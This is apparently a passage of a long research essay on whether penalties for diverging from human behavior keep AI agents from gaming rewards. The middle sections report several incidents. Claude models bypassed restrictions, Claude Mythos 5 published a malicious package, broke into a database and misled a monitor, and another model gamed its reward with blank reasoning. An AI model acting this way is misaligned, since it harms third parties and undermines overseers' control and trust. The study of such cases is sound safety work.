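where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If it rejects R answers in a row, it gives none.

Suppose two safe models each write a certain harmful letter one time in 100,000, and a third model writes it 10 percent of the time. If the third model proposes the letter, the algorithm accepts it only about three times in 10,000. Overall, the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. This resembles a quantilizer's cap, but no one has to specify which model to measure from.

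The method fails when all the models share a fault, which is Hubinger's objection again. If every model gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the rule that waits for the millionth letter, consensus doesn't remove that rule. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long text, in which case the algorithm would often give no answer. Their experiments used artificial distributions and image generation, so they don't show how often a consensus of language models could act for a charity.

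Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, turn the problem in the theorem to the designers' advantage. An open-minded predictor can't rule out that a new event will change how people act, and for the same reason it can't rule out that the event will change how the world behaves. Their agent believes that rewards can be as low as −L, although the real ones always lie between 0 and 1, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain and much to lose. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't exclude a permanent reward of −L, and its estimate of future reward drops. If the estimate falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 999, a 0.2 percent chance of a permanent reward of −L is enough to trigger the handover.

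In familiar situations, this agent maximizes its reward freely instead of imitating anyone, except during occasional periods when it follows a mentor to learn. It descends from a pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They argued informally that the earlier agent would do somewhat better than its human mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the newer agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event unless a mentor has caused it first.

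The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, so an event that takes 30 bits to describe needs an L of at least about a billion multiplied by an unknown constant. The proven limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety also doubles with each bit. "A donor loses money through fraud" would probably take far more than 30 bits to define. If the mentors were short programs rather than people, the guarantee could cover every action they would never take.

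The agent can't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so the rule that stops it from being the first to cause a blackout might also stop it from being the first to cure a disease. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these restraints, and a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop that successor. No computer can run the agent as they define it, and they leave practical approximations and experiments to future work.

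## Evidence on whether staying close to a base policy reduces reward gaming

Most evidence from trained systems concerns simpler bounds than Ebtekar and Cohen's. Researchers usually start with an imitator, train it on a proxy reward with or without a penalty for moving away from its original policy, and then score it on a measure closer to what they wanted. The experiments already described, Carey's three games and Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher, gave mixed results.

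### How true reward rises and then falls

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The OpenAI researchers used GPT-3 models that had been trained to imitate people's answers to written instructions. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

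They then optimized a GPT-3 model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. As the model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

where α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first and β how strongly further optimization drags it down. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

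The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 0 |

For any α and β, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the divergence where the gold score peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

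For a given proxy and method, staying close to the base policy reduces gaming. But designers who have only the proxy score can't tell where the gold score peaks. The gold model was also just a larger reward model. The curves show average scores, so a rare but disastrous answer would hardly have affected them.

The fall in the gold score also implies that the proxy's errors depended on the true reward, or that the two were not both normally distributed. If they had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy reward, by half a point for each point if the errors and the true reward had equal variance.

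The size of the model being optimized made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is mild evidence that a KL budget can be reused on a larger model, though the comparison covered only a fivefold difference in size and agents that write single answers.

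### A penalty or an early stop

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A penalized model stopped improving sooner, much as if its training had ended early.

At a given divergence from the imitator, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the penalized model had a larger gap between its apparent and actual quality. This fits the theory, since a KL-regularized policy gets the most proxy reward possible for its divergence.

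Gao and colleagues describe the penalty as ineffective because it doesn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the base policy. It can still keep a model from going past the distance where the gold score peaks, and designers who can't measure that score need some limit on distance. Ending training at the same distance could work as well.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Gao and colleagues had some evidence that it was sensitive to their training settings. Second, their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), already discourages a model from moving far from its own recent version, which slows its departure from the original imitator. This indirect effect seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they didn't know why.

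A distance from the base policy that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while the gold score improved and when it later declined. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. The researchers conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting either score, while small, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behavior and add little divergence.

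### Later tests on language models

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these verdicts well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the relationship remains uncertain.

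In the same experiments, models with a tight KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length, as did models with few parameters. Correcting for length changed how well models did at a given KL divergence, but it didn't fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

A likely reason is that some kinds of gaming need very little divergence from the base policy. If people write a long answer one time in five, an agent that always writes one has a divergence of about ln 5, or 1.6 nats. A judge that overrates long answers will then reward the agent for writing them, and the bound will barely restrict it, since tightening the bound rules out strange answers well before padded ones.

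Designers also lack a good rule for how much human feedback they need before they can optimize harder. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that above that threshold, more data gave better gold scores. But α and β didn't follow a clear pattern as the data grew, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never identified an explicit law relating them to the amount of data.

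Changing the form of the penalty may help a little. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference in true reward between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the result is much stronger evidence for using some penalty than for choosing chi-squared.

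### Actions and situations in four simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran four simulations in which an agent's actions affect what happens next. In such settings, penalizing the agent's actions can have different effects from penalizing the situations it reaches. Two of the simulations were the traffic and insulin problems described earlier. In the third, the agent set the lockdown level during a COVID-19 outbreak, and the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

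The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
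| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

All four penalties prevented the collapse that occurred when the agent optimized the proxy without a penalty. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, though, any improvement over the base policy from penalizing actions was within the variation between runs.

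Penalizing situations as well let the insulin agent improve a great deal without gaming. With the chi-squared version, it made up 86 percent of the difference between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. The same penalty made up only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. In traffic, even a KL penalty on actions made up 70 percent, so the simpler kind of penalty isn't always inadequate. (The tomato robot did better with the best penalty than with the true reward, presumably because training on the true reward hadn't found the best policy.)

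These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each one by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't do. Even at its best strength, a KL penalty on situations alone was unreliable in traffic. Its median was −1.34, but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. Still, chi-squared penalties and penalties on situations seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more than the best score to designers who have to guess.

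Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. A perfect imitator therefore can't count as reward hacking, however badly the people it imitates behave. The definition makes sense for testing what optimization adds, but it means the experiments can't detect harm an agent has copied.

### Optimization without training

A penalty during training can't restrain optimization that happens afterward. Pan's Berkeley dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), describes *in-context reward hacking*, in which feedback from the world can lead a language model to game a measure without any change to the model itself. An agent running on GPT-4 revised its tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging, and they also became more toxic, even when the prompt told it to avoid toxic tweets. In a similar test of the Claude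 3 family, the larger models did worse, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that a larger model gamed its proxy about as much as a smaller one.

Each of these tweets was an ordinary output of the model, given the feedback it had just received, so the agent's KL divergence from the trained model was zero throughout. A bound could have helped only if it used a different base policy, such as human behavior, and only if people who watched their engagement figures would have been less toxic, which is far from obvious.

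Pan also ran agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated environment where their tools sometimes returned errors. The agents could often recover, but the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took.

For comparison, Pan's dissertation includes agents that learned from reward in text-based adventure games called Machiavelli. Compared with an agent choosing at random, these agents behaved less morally and showed less concern for others' well-being and less aversion to power. This is partly because the designers chose to reward some goals that conflict with moral behavior. Simple measures improved agents' behavior. For example, one language model agent passed up a goal that required killing a character because it had been prompted to behave ethically.

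### When gaming spreads

Learning to game a reward may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published the paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained in coding environments used to develop Claude began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to.

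If gaming spreads in this way, a bound that prevents it early could also prevent much worse behavior. But a KL bound may do little to stop the spread once it has begun. On the persona account discussed earlier, training of this kind makes a malicious character more likely. If the imitator would occasionally play a saboteur, an agent can switch to that character for a fixed amount of divergence, no matter how much it then sabotages. Cohen and colleagues' rules that wait for a new event work similarly.

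### Less goal-directed, or only stopped sooner?

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a KL penalty mainly stops optimization sooner. At a given divergence, a penalized model had the same gold score as an unpenalized one but a higher proxy score. If anything, the penalized model was better at raising the proxy score within a limited divergence, whereas a less goal-directed agent, in the sense used here, should have been worse.

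Scores on a fixed task are poor evidence about goal-directedness, which also concerns what an agent does when its usual method stops working. Everitt and colleagues' measure, which accounts for differences in ability, would be more informative. Researchers could apply it to checkpoints of one model from before and during reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty, and compare checkpoints that have diverged equally from the base model. Equal goal-directedness would mean the penalty only slows optimization, while lower goal-directedness in the penalized checkpoints would mean it changes the kind of agent that training produces.

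Such a test would need to measure pursuit of the proxy separately from pursuit of the designers' aim, because a model that stops trying to do good work and games the score instead would look more goal-directed toward the proxy and less goal-directed toward the aim. The test would also face Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of telling a goal from a more finely specified version of it.

Another approach is to change an agent's circumstances partway through a task and see what it does. Anthropic did this in September 2026 while assessing four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a piece of secret information. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access.

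The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. It then published the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

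This behavior was highly goal-directed, since the model kept changing its route while its aim, the assigned exercise, stayed the same. Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond the exercise. Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The researchers then reran it from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew to be real, was easier to deter, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

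### Imitators trained on rewards

Claude and other current AI agents begin as imitators of human text and are then trained on rewards. Starting this way doesn't keep an agent close to the original model once reward training begins. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Anthropic's findings don't clearly show that reward training caused Mythos 5's persistence. The researchers found examples of biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on, in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but these didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The researchers couldn't identify a single root cause.

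This compares behavior across training, but for a narrower trait than goal-directedness. A steady rate during reinforcement learning could mean the model had the tendency before that training began. People certainly reason this way when they want to finish something, so the tendency could have come from human text. In that case, a bound to human behavior would preserve it.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did so about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to the training environments explain the improvement. If so, designers can reduce reckless behavior by changing what they reward, even without tightening a bound.

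The Mythos 5 incident also bears on whether a bound would keep an agent's reasoning easy to monitor. A KL penalty on the reasoning should discourage a model from drifting into a private shorthand, but readable reasoning can still be wrong or self-serving, as it often is in people. Mythos 5's reasoning was readable, yet it misled one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, which accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

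### Working around restrictions

More ordinary cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October. The report describes four kinds of behavior:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
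- using URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects and considers them much less severe than the security incidents.

A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks described in detail were unrelated to hacking and included web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the cases, but accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

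Pan's agents showed a similar pattern, becoming less safe as they tried to get around more errors. Both results suggest that agents are most likely to do something unwanted when the expected route is blocked. A goal-directed agent and a simple policy imitator should also differ most in that situation.

Even so, the report can't show whether an imitation bound would have helped. Anthropic hasn't published the penalties it used, so outsiders don't know whether these models were trained with a KL penalty, how strong it was, or how far the models moved from the original imitator. The report describes selected cases, not how often they happened under different kinds of training. Anthropic could learn much more by training copies of a model with different penalties and counting how often each copy works around a restriction.

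The cases give some idea of what a bound would have to prevent. People also use URL shorteners and look for ways around paywalls. Suppose they get around such restrictions one time in 20. A quantilizer with q at one tenth could then do so half the time, and an agent with a KL budget of one nat could do so about 55 percent of the time. With a budget of 3 nats, the agent could do so every time. A base policy modeled on people who respect such limits would restrict the agent much more, but designers would have to choose those people deliberately.

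An imitation bound looks more promising for the sensitive form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved homicide in July, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Very few people would do that while trying out a website, so a good model of human behavior should assign that action a very low probability. But few people have been asked to make up tasks for random web pages, so a learned imitator would have had little relevant behavior to copy.

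Anthropic has added protections that don't depend on resemblance to people. It turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Unlike an imitation bound, such a classifier works only against behavior its designers thought to look for.

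## What staying close to human behavior costs in capability

An imitation bound applies to everything an agent does, so it can prevent good work as well as harmful behavior. A classifier that blocks escapes from a test environment barely limits a model's ordinary work.

Keeping an agent close to human behavior can limit how well it performs, because the best policy within the bound may earn less than the best policy outside it. A penalty for departing from human behavior can also slow learning by holding the agent back even from policies the bound allows. An agent that keeps to familiar methods won't discover new ones, so others can't copy them from it. In the tournament of learning rules, a population made up entirely of the winning copiers did well only when copying errors introduced new behaviors.

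Human data also makes it possible to learn some tasks that an agent couldn't practically learn from scratch. Suppose a fundraising campaign succeeds only if the agent gets 20 steps right, with ten options at each step. An agent that starts by choosing at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. If it has learned from people and takes the right step 80 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts. The agent gets this benefit by starting from human behavior, but it loses capability mostly because it has to stay close to that behavior afterward.

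### Go without human games

The clearest comparisons come from games, where winning is exactly what the designers want. DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games and began with random moves. Given a board position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and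 the results of finished games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

The older program also had a different design, so this match alone doesn't show how much human data limits a player's strength. For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves. It predicted 60.4 percent of them correctly, a record at the time. A player built on this network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting human moves. The human-trained player resembles an imitation-bounded planner because its search favors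 moves that people would probably make.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Where its training began | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | random play | 5,185 |

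AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The two programs had the same architecture and learning algorithm, but Master also used board features that its designers had written by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from starting with human games. Master's training also did not penalize departures from human play. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so a program that starts from human games can become far stronger than the best human players.

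Staying close to human behavior limits novelty. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Suppose people would play such a move once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer with q at one tenth could play it at most once in 1,000 times, and an agent under a KL penalty would add 9.2 nats of divergence each time it played the move with probability 1. However, human data would have helped AlphaGo Zero with ladders, a pattern of capture that beginners learn early but that it was slow to learn.

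According to Scientific American, Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Go is unusually well suited to this approach, for reasons that don't apply to a charity's agent. The program had the exact rules and could simulate any game, and a terrible move harmed nobody. Every game also has a winner, so even two random players produce a result to learn from.

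### When the other players are people

Random play is a much worse starting point in StarCraft II, a video game in which players make thousands of small decisions before anyone wins. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar was trained with a KL penalty for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that designers have typically used such penalties to speed up learning and help exploration. They instead used theirs to make an agent better at playing with people.

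In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map. They move simultaneously and need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves, which makes conventions important. A game may have many workable conventions, of which people use only a few, and an agent that learns by playing copies of itself may settle on ones that people don't use.

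DORA, an earlier agent trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else. Starting DORA's training from an imitator of human players helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that the agent still drifted away from conventions that work with people. They therefore penalized departures from human-like play throughout training.

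The planner has the usual KL penalty, with weight λ, for diverging from a model trained on human games. Suppose people make a conventional move 80 percent of the time and a cleverer one 20 percent of the time, and the planner values the conventional move at 1 and the cleverer one at 1.5. It then makes the cleverer move 29 percent of the time if λ is 1, and 97 percent of the time if λ is 0.1. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players differ in λ, with some sticking closely to convention and others playing more for advantage. It predicts what such a mixed group would do, then uses a low λ to choose its own moves.

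Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one artificial agent and six people, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the two highest average scores and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Staying close to human play improved Diplodocus's performance. But Diplodocus modeled many other players as staying closer to human play than it did itself, so the result supports planning around an accurate model of people more than it supports a tight bound on the agent. Much of a charity's work is similar, since donors, employers and journalists have expectations about how an appeal should look.

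Bakhtin and colleagues point out that pure imitators of human players are weaker than the people they copy, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy. An agent held close to such an imitator would therefore be limited to play below human level. Earlier work on Diplomacy found that an agent planning with a KL penalty could predict people's moves at least as well as the imitator did, while playing much more strongly. People plan too, so an agent that departs from a learned imitator to plan may end up closer to human behavior.

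### A base policy that is too sure of itself

A penalty can badly slow learning, as Rudner and colleagues found with simulated robots. Their base policies were neural networks that became overconfident in situations unlike the experts' demonstrations. To isolate the effect of overconfidence, the researchers took a base policy whose predictions were good enough to reach 60 percent of the best possible performance and changed only the variance of those predictions. As they lowered the variance, the penalty became so strong that training became unstable, and the agent's scores stagnated or collapsed.

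In a harder test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to unlatch and open a door, with a reward only for success. The base policies again all predicted the same movements, which opened the door about 80 percent of the time, but they differed in their uncertainty estimates. Agents trained with overconfident estimates from neural networks never succeeded more than 20 percent of the time and eventually got worse, so they did far worse than if they had copied the predicted movements. An agent trained with well-calibrated estimates succeeded nearly every time.

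The networks in these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and it didn't solve the problem. A minimum keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent toward bad predictions. Averaging several networks didn't fully solve the problem either. The method that worked was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the stored demonstrations and becomes less certain the less it resembles them.

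With this kind of base policy, the penalty made learning faster. The agent reached a 90 percent success rate on the door task within 100,000 interactions, about a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. On a running task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15. So staying close to demonstrations doesn't have to slow learning. But Gaussian processes suit data sets of thousands of examples, or perhaps a million, while language models learn from hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Nobody has an equally dependable way to make a language model's predictions uncertain where they should be.

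### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

In 2025 many language model developers decided that the KL penalty was holding back *reasoning training*, which is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One popular method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The original version also penalized divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

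One argument for dropping the penalty is that some rewards are as reliable for unusual solutions as for ordinary ones. This is true of a program that checks whether an equation balances, but not of a reward model.

In theory, though, the penalty should cost little on such problems. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base policy is right with probability p, the best KL-regularized policy is right with probability

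p × e^(1/λ) / [p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p]

| How often the base policy is right | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in 100 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One time in 10,000 | 69% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One time in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| One time in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | nearly 100% |

A strong penalty puts rare solutions out of reach, and in practice even a weight of 0.001 can matter a lot, though in theory it should hardly matter. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of this weight on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the second stage of training, the penalty quickly pulled the model back until it was almost identical to the reference model, and its scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, stopped improving much. The developers set the penalty to zero for every model they released. They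 applied the penalty token by token, so the weight isn't exactly comparable with those in the table, but a model that returns to its starting point is far from the theoretical best. The penalty seems to have slowed learning rather than lowered the best performance the model could reach.

Other tests found smaller effects. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty raised average scores by 2.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.9 points for one with 7 billion. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), which tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters, removing the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.6 and 0.2 points under two training methods and lowered it by 0.8 under a third. *CPPO* (2025), which proposes a faster form of GRPO, omits the penalty from its calculations, citing a finding by Hu and colleagues that removing it doesn't impair reasoning.

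Some developers regretted removing the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about the layout of spaces. Training easily collapsed without the penalty, but a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The developers also found the model gaming its reward by leaving its reasoning blank. When they began rewarding length, the model padded some answers with extra empty tags. They concluded that they needed a better reward, which a tiny KL penalty can't replace.

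*APO* (2025) reports a tradeoff in models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, a model's reasoning improved faster at first, but its performance later declined as it forgot what it knew. With the penalty, it improved more slowly and steadily and did better on general tests throughout. The reward for reasoning doesn't measure general ability, so forgetting is a hidden cost in the sense used here, and the penalty reduced it.

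A penalty can also stabilize training without keeping a model close to human behavior. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's errors grew during training when rewards were rare and there was no penalty. The researchers trained their models from scratch, so they had no human imitator to measure divergence from. They instead penalized divergence from the version of the model that had produced the latest batch of answers. Such a penalty limits the size of each step but not how far the model eventually moves, so its success isn't evidence for an imitation bound.

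Most of these experiments used small models and tested them on problems much like the training problems. The results give a fair idea of how much the penalty reduces accuracy on such problems, but almost no evidence of how much protection developers lose, because a wrong answer to a competition problem can't cause serious harm, such as financial loss.

### Can training find what the base model never would?

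If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, a loose bound sacrifices very little capability. For the agent to always find a solution that the base model finds one time in 1,000, the bound must allow ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of divergence from the base model. A bound would sacrifice much more capability if the base model would almost never write the best solutions.

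Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and after training it always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |
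| 50 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model is three times as good with one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems in total.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but fewer when k was large. This held across several families of models and training methods, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training achieves. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher, did add new patterns of reasoning. That suggests better demonstrators could improve capability without loosening the bound.

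When k is large, a high pass@k score can reflect lucky guesses. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 63 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues' analysis of the reasoning itself is less open to this objection than their scores are. Whether a model "could already produce" a solution is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. In practice, it matters whether anyone could run enough attempts to find the solution.

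*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the problems come in a suitable order. Suppose a hard problem requires four separate insights, and the base model has each of them one time in 100. It solves the whole problem one time in 100 million, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reinforce. If the model first practices on problems that need only one of the insights, it succeeds about once in 100 attempts and can soon learn to have that insight reliably. After it has done the same for the other three, it can solve the hard problem.

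The base model could produce each step, but it would need a very large number of attempts to produce the whole solution. Solving the problem every time requires 18.4 nats of divergence from the base model. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent could solve it at most 58 percent of the time. Designers could get around this limit by resetting the base policy to the improved model between stages, but the bound would then no longer measure divergence from human behavior.

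Yue and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. The finding about how training affected those models doesn't establish a limit on what training can do.

### Beyond what people know

A mathematical proof has now refuted the stronger claim, made by some people, that a system that began by imitating people can never go beyond human knowledge. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had long failed to prove. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

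Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the famous P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. The determinant and the permanent add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A program can calculate the determinant with relatively few additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent needs more than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound for a table with n rows as

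exp[Ω((log n)^(4/3))]

where Ω means "at least a constant times". OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker.

According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to compress the calculation in a far from obvious way and then finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said the advance went far beyond earlier techniques, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese newspaper article.

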